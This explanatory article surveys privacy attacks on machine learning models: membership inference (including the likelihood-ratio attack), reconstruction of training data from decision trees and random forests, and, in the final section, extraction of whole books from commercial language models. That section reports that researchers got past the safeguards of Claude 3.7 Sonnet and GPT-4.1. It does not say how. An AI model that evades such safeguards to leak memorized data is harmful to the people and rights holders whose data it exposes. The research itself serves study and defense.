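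The training method affects how much of this space an adapter uses for individual examples. Tan, Du and Feng planted two-digit secrets in the answers to some training examples. An adapter trained to reproduce the answers stored 92% of the information in the secrets. Another adapter, trained by trial and error with a reward for each correct answer, stored none of it because it so rarely guessed a secret.

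Other estimates are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could recall a set of made-up facts without error. They found a capacity of 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter for small networks that memorize random labels. The estimates differ partly because the tasks do. Training time also matters. The models of Tan, Du and Feng stored 14% to 34% less after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Longer or better training might always store more, so all of these figures are lower limits on capacity.

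Even so, a network can hold far more than a points score. At 3.8 bits per parameter, a million-parameter network trained on the 4,772 patients whose data produced 2HELPS2B could hold about 800 bits on each patient, more than enough for a row of ten lab results. A score with six small whole-number weights could hold 0.004 bits on each.

The largest language models are different because they have so much training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could store only about 0.002 bits per token on average. In their experiments, models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity, then stored less about each passage as they learned more general patterns.

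Training on more data made membership inference harder. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes and tested a simple attack. It scored 0.96 with 19 million short passages and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their formula predicts that the attack would fail on most modern language models. But that prediction is about the average passage, and language models do repeat some of their training text word for word.

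### Averages that identified people

People can be at risk even when nobody has trained a model. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a mixture of many people's, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The method uses positions in the genome where people's DNA letters differ. An attacker who has Anna's genome needs only the allele frequencies, the percentages of each letter at each position, for the mixture and the general population.

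Suppose a certain letter at one position in the genome has a frequency of 30% in the population and 31% in a pool of 1,000 people's DNA. If Anna has this letter, the pool is slightly closer to her than the population is, which is very weak evidence that she is in it. If she doesn't, the difference is very weak evidence that she isn't. An attacker repeats this for every position and adds up the results. The differences mostly cancel out if Anna is not in the pool, but tend to point the same way if she is.

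With m independent positions and n people in the pool, the best such test separates members from non-members by about √(m/n) standard deviations. For 1,000 people and 100 positions, the separation is 0.3, which makes the test almost useless. With 25,000 positions it is 5, and an attacker who sets the threshold halfway between the two groups identifies 99.4% of members and mistakes 0.6% of non-members for members. With 100,000 positions, the error rate falls below one in a million. Neighboring positions are often inherited together, so a real attacker needs more of them, but the equipment Homer and colleagues used can read hundreds of thousands.

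A list of percentages is easy to understand, and each one reveals almost nothing about Anna. The danger comes from publishing many more percentages than there are people in the pool. Long and colleagues report that, in response to the finding, the US National Institutes of Health removed from public websites the combined results of studies that search whole genomes for links to disease.

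## Do all interpretable models leak alike?

A decision tree is about as easy to follow as a points score. A doctor starts at the top, answers one question about the patient at each step, and ends at a leaf, which gives the prediction. The designer of a points score usually fixes its length in advance, but the software that grows a tree can keep adding questions as long as they separate the training records better. A large tree can have leaves that hold a single patient's training record.

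In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest-neighbor models and decision trees on seven datasets. They trained each model on samples of 10,000 records and attacked it with shadow models, using only the probabilities it returned. Logistic regression and naive Bayes are additive scores. Naive Bayes counts how common each feature is within each class and adds up the evidence, treating the features as unrelated. A nearest-neighbor model keeps all its training records and classifies each new case by a vote of the five most similar ones.

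The table shows what percentage of the records the attack identified as training data were in fact training data. Random guessing would score 50. The neural network figures come from Shokri and colleagues, who trained their models separately, so that column is only a rough comparison.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbors | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
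| Census answers, 2 income groups | 50 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 53 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 52 |
| Color photos, 10 classes | 70 | 50 | 66 | 84 | 78 |
| Purchases, 10 types of shopper | 65 | 51 | 54 | 74 | 55 |
| Purchases, 20 types | 76 | 51 | 55 | 82 | 59 |
| Purchases, 50 types | 82 | 52 | 58 | 89 | 86 |
| Purchases, 100 types | 84 | 55 | 60 | 92 | 94 |

The tree was the most exposed model on every dataset except the last, where the neural network was slightly more exposed. Attack accuracy against naive Bayes stayed close to guessing on every dataset, although it was a fraction of a point lower against another model on the census answers and the digits.

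The two additive scores are 29 points apart on the last dataset, even though both have one number for each product and type of shopper. This is probably because they compute those numbers differently. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 1,000 seizure patients had a fever. Naive Bayes stores a frequency of 30%, and without Anna, one of the 300, it would store 29.93%. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, and with enough features it can find a combination that fits one unusual person.

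A single record can change a tree much more. Suppose Anna is the only young patient without earlier seizures who went on to have one. The software can add questions that separate her from the others, creating a new branch that predicts seizures for anyone like her. Without her record, the branch would not exist. Truex and colleagues say this sensitivity is why trees are so easy to attack.

The low scores for nearest neighbors apply only to an attacker with black-box access. A nearest-neighbor model consists of its stored training records, so anyone who gets the model file gets the training data.

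The data mattered as much as the kind of model. Attacks on trees were much weaker on the census answers than on the purchases, and they grew stronger as the number of shopper types rose. With more classes, each class covers a smaller region of records, so a single record is more likely to move a boundary. The attacker also didn't need to know that the target was a tree. Against a tree that sorted shoppers into 20 types, logistic regression shadow models worked as well as tree shadow models.

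### Deep trees and small leaves

These scores are averages over many people, and they come from one way of growing trees. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) varied the settings that control a tree's growth, such as its maximum depth and the minimum number of records in a leaf. They also tested random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many trees. They ran the record-by-record attack of Carlini and colleagues with 100 shadow models on six datasets, most of them medical.

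Deep trees with few records per leaf were the riskiest. The same settings tended to be risky on every dataset, so Preen and Smith could learn simple warning rules from one dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients and apply them to the other five. For single trees, the rules flagged 86% to 98% of the riskiest fifth of settings. Avoiding the flagged settings still allowed the most accurate tree on five of the six datasets, and on the sixth it lowered the tree's own AUC by only 0.0011.

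Preen and Smith checked how often the attack could identify members while wrongly flagging few non-members. The attack beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin in only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model and settings at a false-positive rate of 1%, and in 97 at a rate of 0.1%. Three of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 patients, so these rates allow only a handful of false positives, which makes luck hard to rule out. When Preen and Smith instead compared the attack's highest-ranked records with its lowest-ranked ones, the difference was nearly always significant. Tree models therefore often leak a little about many people, but it is much harder to show that they expose a particular person with near certainty.

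Some checks take less work than running an attack. Statistics offices usually refuse to publish a table in which a cell covers too few people, and a tree divides people into cells the same way. Preen and Smith looked for small leaves, for models with too many parameters for the number of records, and for groups in which everyone had the same outcome. Nearly every model that failed their combined check also leaked under attack. Some models that passed leaked too, so the check can show that a tree is unsafe to release but not that it is safe.

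### What a tree's counts reveal

Someone who has the tree itself can learn more than its predictions. The widely used software library scikit-learn stores with each tree how many training records of each class reached each question and leaf. In *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) worked out how far these counts narrow down the possible training data. The example below adapts one of theirs.

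A clinic knows how many seizures each of its four patients had last week (0 to 5), whether she has had brain surgery, and whether she takes one, two or three drugs. That allows 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 different records. The clinic trains a decision tree to predict which patients will go home within a week, and shares the model file.

| Leaf | Patients in it | Possible records for each |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 1, who went home | 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 |
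| Two or three drugs, at most one seizure | 1, who went home | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Two or three drugs, two or more seizures | 2, who stayed | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

Before seeing the tree, an attacker has log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits of uncertainty about each patient, or 20.7 bits about all four. Afterwards he has 3.6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14.6 bits, so the tree removes 29% of his uncertainty. He learns nothing about surgery, because the tree doesn't use it. But he can now rule out some people with certainty. The only patient on one drug went home within a week, so anyone who took one drug and stayed longer was not in the data.

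A rule list can leak more than a tree of the same size because its rules apply in order. Suppose the first rule covers patients who have had surgery and take three drugs. An attacker then knows that no patient under a later rule meets both conditions, though he can't determine either fact about a particular patient.

The calculation treats all the remaining records as equally likely. An attacker who knew which drugs and operations were common could do better.

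Ferry and colleagues used this measure to compare greedy and optimal software for building trees and rule lists. Greedy software picks the best question at each step and never goes back. Optimal software searches for the most accurate tree or list of a given size and proves that no other of that size is more accurate. The researchers trained models with both on census answers and on COMPAS data, a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, used to study rearrest predictions.

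Optimal models held more information about the training data than greedy models of the same size, but they were also much more accurate. When accuracy was equal, the optimal models always held less. Greedy software adds questions that later turn out to be unnecessary, and each one still reveals something about the people whose records passed through it. A hospital that wants a tree of a certain accuracy can therefore reduce leakage by using more computing time to find the smallest one.

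The leakage varied from person to person. In the census data, optimal lists of up to ten rules removed about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people and more than 40% for the most exposed. In a tree, people at the end of a long branch are the most exposed, because every question along the branch reveals something about them.

### Rebuilding the data behind a random forest

A random forest combines many trees, often a hundred, and averages their predictions. To make the trees differ, the software limits each question to a random selection of the features. The forest is opaque because nobody can follow a hundred deep trees at once, even though a person could follow any one of them.

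For an attacker, each extra tree is more evidence. Suppose the clinic releases a second tree, grown from the same four patients. It asks about surgery and then whether the patient had more than two seizures, and each of its four leaves holds one patient:

- **Surgery, at most two seizures:** went home.
- **Surgery, three or more seizures:** stayed.
- **No surgery, at most two seizures:** stayed.
- **No surgery, three or more seizures:** went home.

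Neither tree identifies the patients, so the attacker has to work out which leaf in one tree matches which leaf in the other.

1. The second tree shows that one patient who went home had no surgery and at least three seizures. In the first tree, the two patients who went home are one on a single drug and one with at most a single seizure. She must be the one on a single drug.
2. The other patient who went home therefore had surgery, at most one seizure, and two or three drugs.
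3. According to the first tree, both patients who stayed had at least two seizures. According to the second, the one without surgery had at most two. She had exactly two, a number that neither tree gives.

The four patients had 12, 8, 16 and 16 possible records after the first tree. They now have 3, 4, 6 and 2.

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, 2024) automated this reasoning with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Every reconstructed record must land in one leaf of each tree, its features must match the answers that lead there, and the number of records of each class in each leaf must match the stored counts. The attacker needs the file, the number of training records and the possible values of each feature.

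The researchers sampled 100 records at a time from COMPAS, the census answers and a set of credit-card customers, and trained forests of up to 100 trees on each sample. They then matched the reconstructed records to the real ones and measured the error by counting the features that differed. For the deepest forests, the error fell to zero on all three datasets. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, reconstructing the COMPAS records took an average of 101 seconds.

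Those forests used every training record once in every tree. Developers more often use bootstrap sampling, which draws a separate sample of the data, with replacement, for each tree. Some records appear several times in a tree's sample, and about a third don't appear at all. The attacker has to guess how often each tree used each record, so the solver looks for the most likely answer. The attack still recovered most of the data, but beyond a certain point adding trees no longer reduced the error. As with the neural network's secret random start, the protection comes from random choices the attacker can't see, not from the model's complexity.

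Without bootstrap sampling, adding trees made the forest harder for a person to read but easier for the solver to reverse, because each new tree added different counts of the same people.

The experiments were limited to small training sets with only yes-or-no features. For a feature such as age, the attack would recover only the range between two of the forest's thresholds. In theory, reconstruction can become intractable, and with bootstrap sampling the solver found no solution within its time limit for four of the five largest credit-card forests. However, Ferry and colleagues report that in practice the solving time grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of records, and that they could rebuild considerably larger datasets with very little error.

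An owner can make the attack harder by deleting the counts before sharing the file, or by adding random noise to them, as some differentially private trees and rule lists do. Deleting the counts would not remove all the evidence, because every leaf must have held at least one training record.

### Releasing several good trees

Many trees can predict almost equally well on the same data, and a developer who tries many settings will usually produce several of them. Researchers call the set of all nearly optimal models a Rashomon set. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much an attacker learns from one such tree and from many.

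For a single tree, they proved that the information about the training data grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. The proof counts the possible trees, much like the count of possible points scores in the last section. Take a tree with five leaves and 15 yes-or-no features. It can have 14 shapes, each of its four questions has 30 options (a feature and a direction), and each leaf predicts one of two outcomes:

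14 × 30⁴ × 2⁵ ≈ 363 million trees, or about 28 bits

The tree can reveal at most those 28 bits about everyone in the training data combined, which is why Hsu and colleagues describe small trees as private. But the proof covers only the tree's questions and predictions. If the tree was trained on 100 records and the file also stores how many of each class reached each leaf, those ten counts can add as many as 42 bits. The developer can avoid this by publishing the tree as a diagram without the counts.

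An organization might share several of its best trees to be transparent or to satisfy a regulator. It might also want spare models, because an input designed to fool one tree often fails on another that makes different predictions. To test how much sharing several trees reduces privacy, Hsu and colleagues applied Ferry and colleagues' forest attack to collections of trees, using the stored counts.

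The COMPAS experiment used five samples of 100 people, each described by 15 yes-or-no features. Each sample had, on average, about 27,400 small trees whose score, which combines errors with a penalty for extra leaves, was within 0.02 of the best. The attacker received one tree, then two, and so on up to 200, and the reconstructions improved with more trees.

The choice of trees also mattered. On all six datasets tested, the attacker learned less from trees whose predictions resembled those of the best tree than from trees chosen to disagree with each other, because a similar tree mostly repeats information he already has. He learned even more from trees spread evenly between these two extremes.

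Hsu and colleagues turned this into a rule for release by letting the attacker's error fall by up to 35% from a baseline. On COMPAS, that limit allowed only two trees, although releasing up to seven would still have brought worthwhile gains in resistance to attacks that fool the model. On a set of diabetes records, it allowed 120. The 35% limit is arbitrary, and the owner of sensitive records might choose a stricter one.

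An attacker learned less from a single tree with few leaves than from a single tree with many. As the number of trees grew, however, he came to learn more from a collection of small trees than from a collection of large ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest this may be because small trees differ more from one another, but they did not test this explanation.

They also argue that releasing many models doesn't necessarily expose whether a particular person was in the data. If one record out of n changes, every tree in the set stays within the original tolerance plus 2/n. With 7,000 records, that is a change of about 0.0003, so almost the same trees qualify with or without Anna. With the 100 records in the COMPAS experiment, it is 0.02, which doubles the tolerance and makes the guarantee very weak. The argument also doesn't cover stored counts, which can change when one record does, even if the trees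 stay the same. An attacker who can rebuild the records doesn't need a separate membership test.

Neural networks can also show this effect. Hsu and colleagues ran a simple membership attack on groups of small networks that performed about equally well. The attack sometimes became more accurate as the group grew, though not on every dataset or at every step.

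## Does hiding the parameters stop membership inference?

The solver that rebuilt whole datasets from random forests needed the model files. An owner can block it by keeping those files private and letting outsiders only submit records and read the predictions. But even without the files, an attacker can often work out whether someone was in the training data.

Shokri and colleagues tested membership inference on services from Google and Amazon that trained models on their customers' data. Neither company revealed what kind of model it used, even to the customer. The researchers had each service train models on 10,000 shopping records, then attacked them through the standard public interface. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers developed the attack using shadow models, which they trained to imitate the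 target. When they made up all the data for the shadow models, accuracy on Google's models was still 90%. Accuracy was over 70% on a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas.

These averages don't show whether an attacker could be sure about anyone. When Carlini and colleagues ran the same method on an image classifier and allowed it to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, it identified 0.3% of members. Their own attack, which also uses only the model's outputs, identified 8.4%.

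### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which tests each record separately. Researchers widely regard it as the strongest black-box attack for someone with enough computing power to train many shadow models.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict seizures and lets outsiders query it. An attacker has Anna's record and knows that she later had seizures.

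1. He collects records of similar patients and trains 128 networks on random samples of them, adding Anna's record to half of the samples.
2. He asks each network for the probability that Anna will have seizures and converts it to log-odds. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, which he can describe with an average and a standard deviation.
3. Anna's EEG is unusual for someone who has seizures, so the networks trained without her are unsure. Their average log-odds are 0.5, a probability of 62%. The networks trained with her average 3, or 95%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1.
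4. He queries the hospital's network once. It gives Anna a probability of 95%, so her log-odds are 2.94.
5. He compares the heights of the two bell curves at 2.94. Their ratio is e^(((2.94 − 0.5)² − (2.94 − 3)²) / 2), or about 20.

The hospital's network is therefore about 20 times as likely to give this answer if Anna's record was in its training data. If the attacker first put the chance that it was at 50%, he is now 95% sure. If he put it at 10%, he is now 69% sure.

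Suppose the network also gives 95% for Ben, whose EEG is typical of patients who have seizures. Networks trained without Ben average 2.8 and networks trained with him average 3, so the ratio is 1.01 and the attacker learns almost nothing. An attack that applied one threshold to everyone would reach the same conclusion about Anna and Ben.

The attacker can reduce the computation by training only networks without Anna and estimating how often one of them would be this confident about her. In the example, that is 0.7% of the time. He can train these networks before choosing a target and reuse them for everyone. This version identified 7.1% of members in the experiment where the full attack identified 8.4%.

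Limiting the number of queries does little to stop LiRA. With a single query per image, it still identified 5.6% of members, and also querying mirrored and shifted copies raised this to 8.4%.

Keeping the design of the network secret doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues attacked a network that somebody else had trained, using shadow models with a different number of layers, and the share of members they identified fell only from 5% to 4%. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training data didn't overlap with the target's, but it got weaker when the two datasets came from different sources. A hospital with unusual patients may therefore get some protection because nobody else has similar records, whether or not it publishes its model.

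### When the owner returns only a label

LiRA needs the probability that the model assigns to the true outcome. If the hospital's service returns only "seizures" or "no seizures", the attacker gets much less information.

An attacker could fall back on the simple rule from Yeom and colleagues and guess that everyone whose data the model classifies correctly was in the training set, but many of his guesses would be wrong. One image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained was right about all its training images and 60% of new ones, so if one person in ten were in the training set, only 16% of these guesses would be correct. A wrong answer from the model would be more informative, because any image this classifier got wrong could not have been in its training set.

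The attacker can improve on this by sending several altered copies of a record, because training often includes such copies and the model learns to label them correctly. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks using only labels can match the average accuracy of attacks that use shadow models and probabilities. They leave open whether any label-only attack can identify members while wrongly flagging almost no one else.

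Returning only labels protects an additive score less than it protects a network. An attacker can copy a logistic regression from its labels alone, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and then calculate the missing probabilities. Copying a network takes many more queries, so complexity is an advantage here, although a small additive score usually reveals little about any one person. The next section covers commercial language models, many of which also return less than full probabilities (*Have You Ever Seen Them?*, 2026).

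### Does the best attack need the parameters?

An attacker with the parameters can do everything a black-box attacker can, without query limits or monitoring. Whether he can do more depends on how training works.

Training is partly random, so the same records can lead to many different sets of parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assumed that the chance of ending up with a particular set depends only on its total loss. The loss on one record measures how badly the model predicts it, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true outcome. Their assumption is

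probability of the parameters ∝ e^(−total loss / T)

where a larger T means more randomness. Suppose the attacker knows every training record except Anna's and wants to know whether hers was there too. He compares the probability of the hospital's parameters with and without her. The loss on the other records appears in both, so it cancels:

likelihood ratio = e^((typical loss − Anna's loss) / T)

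The typical loss is roughly the loss on Anna's record for models trained without it, which the attacker can estimate with shadow models. He can calculate her actual loss from a single prediction. The parameters don't appear anywhere else in the formula, so having them would not improve his guess. If real training worked like this, a hospital that returned exact probabilities would gain no protection against membership inference by hiding its parameters.

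Suri, Zhang and Evans showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. This method adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of records. The formula above would hold if the steps shrank toward zero and the software added a particular kind of noise, but real training takes sizeable steps and stops after a limited number of them. The chance of ending up with a set of parameters then depends on the loss, how sharply the loss curves near those parameters, and how far they are from the nearest minimum. The researchers derived the best attack for this kind of training and found that it needs the parameters.

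Their proof also assumes, among other things, that removing a single record would not change the curvature or the lowest loss that training can reach. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold as long as the record is not an outlier. But patients whose records are outliers are the most exposed to membership inference, and the theorem is least reliable for them.

An attacker who needs a model's parameters may be able to get them even if the owner doesn't publish them. An attacker can work out the coefficients of a logistic regression from its exact probabilities, so for an additive score on a public website, being able to query the model is almost the same as having its parameters.

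### What the parameters add

The parameters of the line the clinic fitted to its patients' lengths of stay can reveal whether someone's record was in the data. Earlier, the attacker used the two sums that must equal zero to solve for Anna's record. If he already has her record, he can use the same sums to check whether the clinic used it. The sums over the other three patients are −0.75 and −3.75, and Anna's record adds exactly 0.75 and 3.75, bringing both to zero, so her record was in the data. If the clinic had fitted the line without her, the sums over the other three would already have been zero.

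The line predicts a stay of 10.25 days and she stayed 11, but a line fitted to other patients could have come equally close, so her prediction alone would not have settled the question.

Suri and colleagues used the same principle to build an attack on neural networks. They calculated each record's pull on the parameters and checked whether the candidate record's pull balances that of all the others. They compared this attack with LiRA, which used 127 shadow models for each target. The table shows each attack's AUC and the share of members it identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

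| Model | AUC, LiRA | AUC, with parameters | Members found, LiRA | Members found, with parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 100 types of shopper | 0.644 | 0.703 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Network, photos of clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Logistic regression, odd or even digits | 0.568 | 0.542 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

On the shopping data, access to the parameters almost tripled the number of members found. On the logistic regression, the attack with parameters did slightly worse than LiRA, partly because Suri and colleagues trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, which only gets close to the optimum. If the software had found the exact optimum, an attacker who knew all the other records could have checked the sums, as in the clinic's case, and been almost certain whether each person's record was used in training.

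The attack with parameters has a big advantage over LiRA because it uses all the other training records. To see whether this explained the difference, Suri and colleagues gave the same records to two black-box attacks. On a smaller version of the shopping data, these had AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the attack with parameters. But ordinary LiRA had an AUC of 0.767 without the other records. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, so the two black-box attacks must have used it badly, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much the parameters help. Suri and colleagues say the gap to the best black-box attack is unknown.

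The attack becomes much less accurate when the attacker lacks many of the other records. With a random 90% of them, its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.733, slightly below the 0.743 that LiRA reached on the same kind of model, although it still found more members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 80% of the records it did worse than LiRA on both measures, and with 20% its AUC was 0.577. The missing records also affect the parameters, and the attacker cannot distinguish their effects from those of Anna's record.

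The attack with parameters also had a lower AUC than LiRA on a larger network with four layers. It reached 0.768, compared with LiRA's 0.843, and only after the researchers adjusted one of its settings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though, it found 12% of members, while LiRA found 9%.

Few outsiders know at least nine in ten of the training records, but a model's owner knows all of them. The attack is a useful safety check for the owner because it requires no shadow models or spare data to train them on. Checking 1,000 records took about one hour, compared with three for LiRA. The two attacks also tend to flag different people, so an owner who runs only one will miss some of those at risk.

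Researchers still disagree about how much an outsider gains from the parameters. *LeakBoost* (2026) says white-box attacks, which use the parameters, typically get stronger signals. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, say these attacks sometimes yield marginal gains, and that the loss on a record is the best single clue to its membership. *ImpMIA* (2025) introduces an attack that starts from a pool of candidate records, looks for the combination of their gradients that best reproduces the parameters, and treats the records that contribute most as members. It also notes that white-box access is becoming more realistic because many owners now publish their models' weights.

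The best-supported view for now is that exact output probabilities give an ordinary attacker most of what he needs to infer membership, even when the parameters are hidden. Hiding the parameters mainly hinders an attacker who already knows almost everyone in the training data.

### Do these attacks threaten real people?

All of this would matter less if membership inference rarely worked outside the laboratory. Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on networks they had trained to avoid overfitting by altering the training images at random, switching off parts of the network during training and penalizing large parameters. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that LiRA identified on a standard set of color photos fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they started from a network pretrained on a large public collection of images. (A variant of the attack that assumes the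 same spread of scores for every image identified slightly more, 3.5% and 0.8%.) Accuracy on new images also rose, from 93.6% to 94.1% with the three training measures and to 97.0% when they started from the pretrained network.

The attacker must also choose how high a likelihood ratio justifies an accusation. In many experiments, researchers set this threshold using the target model's true members, which a real attacker cannot do. Jebreel and Sánchez set it with shadow models instead, aiming for one false accusation per 100,000 non-members. For the carefully trained networks, 91% of accusations were correct when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was. For the networks pretrained on public images, the figures were 71% and 49%.

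Which images LiRA flagged also depended heavily on chance. The researchers repeated the experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds, which determine things like the network's starting parameters. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367, or 7.6%, in all twelve. The overall ranking of images from most to least exposed was much steadier. A hospital therefore can't rely on the flags from a single test to find its most exposed patients. The instability does little to protect those patients, because the hospital publishes one particular network, and an attacker needs to be right about only that one.

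The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues goes further and sets conditions that an attack must meet before it counts as a genuine threat:

- **The data:** The training set must cover everyone in some population. No two people in it may match on what the attacker knows but differ on what he wants to find out. The attacker's prior knowledge must also be plausible.
- **The model:** It must be no more than 10 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, and its accuracy must be within 5% of the best known model for the task.
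- **The attack:** It must reach the 95% precision described earlier, without costing as much as training the model itself.

The review covers 13 black-box attacks on neural networks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 37 combinations where the reviewers could measure overfitting, 27 used models that overfitted too much. Only 12 of the 50 models with a known accuracy were good enough to be worth deploying. The attack reached the required precision in 16 of the 61 combinations. No combination met all the conditions on the model and the attack.

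The condition on the data leads to what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. Suppose an attacker knows Anna's age and sex and hopes to learn her diagnosis by linking her to a training record. If the data covers only some of the population, the record could belong to another woman of the same age, so Anna can deny that it is hers. If the data covers everyone, the attacker already knows she is in it and learns nothing new from a membership attack.

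This argument works for a national census, but not for a hospital. The training data for a seizure score might include every patient the hospital monitored in a given year, and an attacker may not know that Anna was one of them. Learning that she was in the data would reveal that the hospital had monitored her. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership alone can be sensitive, so their paradox applies mainly to guessing attributes.

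Their condition on computation is also too strict for small models. They count an attack as too demanding if it needs two or more extra models, regardless of their size. The attack by Long and colleagues on handwritten digits met all the other conditions on the model and the attack, and failed only because it used 50 extra networks, though it was certain about just one image. Carlini and colleagues could train one of their networks for color photos in six minutes, so training 256 would take about a day. A points score or a small tree takes almost no time to train.

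The review's test for overfitting measures only the gap in accuracy between training data and new data, so it can miss models that expose people. The network from which LiRA identified 10.3% of members would pass the test, because it was only about 6 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Yet its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images as on the training images. Carlini and colleagues also found pairs of models with identical gaps in accuracy in which one model was a hundred times as vulnerable as the other.

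They also tested whether unusual records are more exposed by adding 1,000 images to a training set of 50,000. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than the originals. Images that the researchers had labeled at random, and therefore usually wrongly, were much easier to detect. A patient whose outcome goes against the rest of her record is in a similar position.

Many researchers measure membership inference for a different reason, as an early sign of worse leakage. They think that in most cases it does little harm by itself, as Suri and colleagues say. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls it the most general form of data leakage, with attribute inference and the extraction of training data as stronger attacks. Someone who can recover Anna's record from a model, and knows he has done so, has also learned that she was in the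 data. If the best membership attack fails, the stronger attacks on individuals should fail too. Dodd and colleagues therefore treat that attack's success rate as a limit on what other attacks can achieve. They also connect it to the test in European data protection law of whether anyone is reasonably likely to be able to single a person out.

A successful membership attack is weaker evidence because it shows only that a model retains some trace of a record, which may be far too little to recover anything else about the person. Jebreel and colleagues worry that owners who treat every such trace as a serious risk will add noise to their models and make them less accurate. In health care, they argue, even a 1% loss of accuracy can have serious consequences, particularly for patients with rare diseases. They would prefer that owners train on a random sample of the available records, so that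 anyone can plausibly deny being included, and replace the most unusual values with artificial ones. But rare diseases often produce the most unusual values, so replacing those values could also make the model worse for these patients.

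## Do closed language models keep their training data private?

Unlike a classifier, which can only score a record the attacker already has, a language model can output a training record to someone who has never seen it. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and training adjusts it to predict the tokens that came next in real documents. If it has learned a document closely enough, it can predict that document's tokens one after another and so reproduce it.

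The best-known commercial language models are opaque and closed, and many return only text, without probabilities. If opacity protects the people whose data trained a model, it should protect them here.

### What counts as extraction

Researchers usually test what a model has memorized by giving it the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. A standard test supplies 50 tokens and requires the model to reproduce the next 50 exactly. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to patient records. By its definition, a model has memorized the end of Anna's record if it outputs that end when given the earlier events, with the most probable token selected at each step.

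This test shows what the model has stored, which can be much more than a stranger could extract. Someone who has the first half of Anna's discharge letter already knows that she was in hospital. An attacker who has only her name must find another prompt that makes the model output the letter.

In another way the test can miss leakage. Most services pick each token partly at random, so an attacker can ask again and again. If one attempt produces the passage with probability q, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

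1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a q of one in 100,000, he needs about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance.

A correct continuation also doesn't prove memorization, because many medical phrases are easy to guess. Developers can avoid this problem by planting random strings, called canaries, in the training data. A model could not guess a canary from general knowledge, so if it outputs one, it has memorized that string.

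### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They saw only the text each service returned. They gave a model the opening words of a book and, if it continued roughly correctly, kept asking for more. Then they measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches.

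Researchers extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorized.

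Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The researchers mostly picked books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized by another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and they used different settings for each service. The percentages therefore don't show how much of a typical book these models have memorized, or which company's model leaks most. Still, the experiments show that a model can recite a training document almost in full even when the company hides its parameters and probabilities.

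Unlike a private person's record, a famous novel has a first sentence that anyone can look up and use as a prompt. The novel also probably appears many times in the training data, in full copies and in quotations, while Anna's letter might appear only once.

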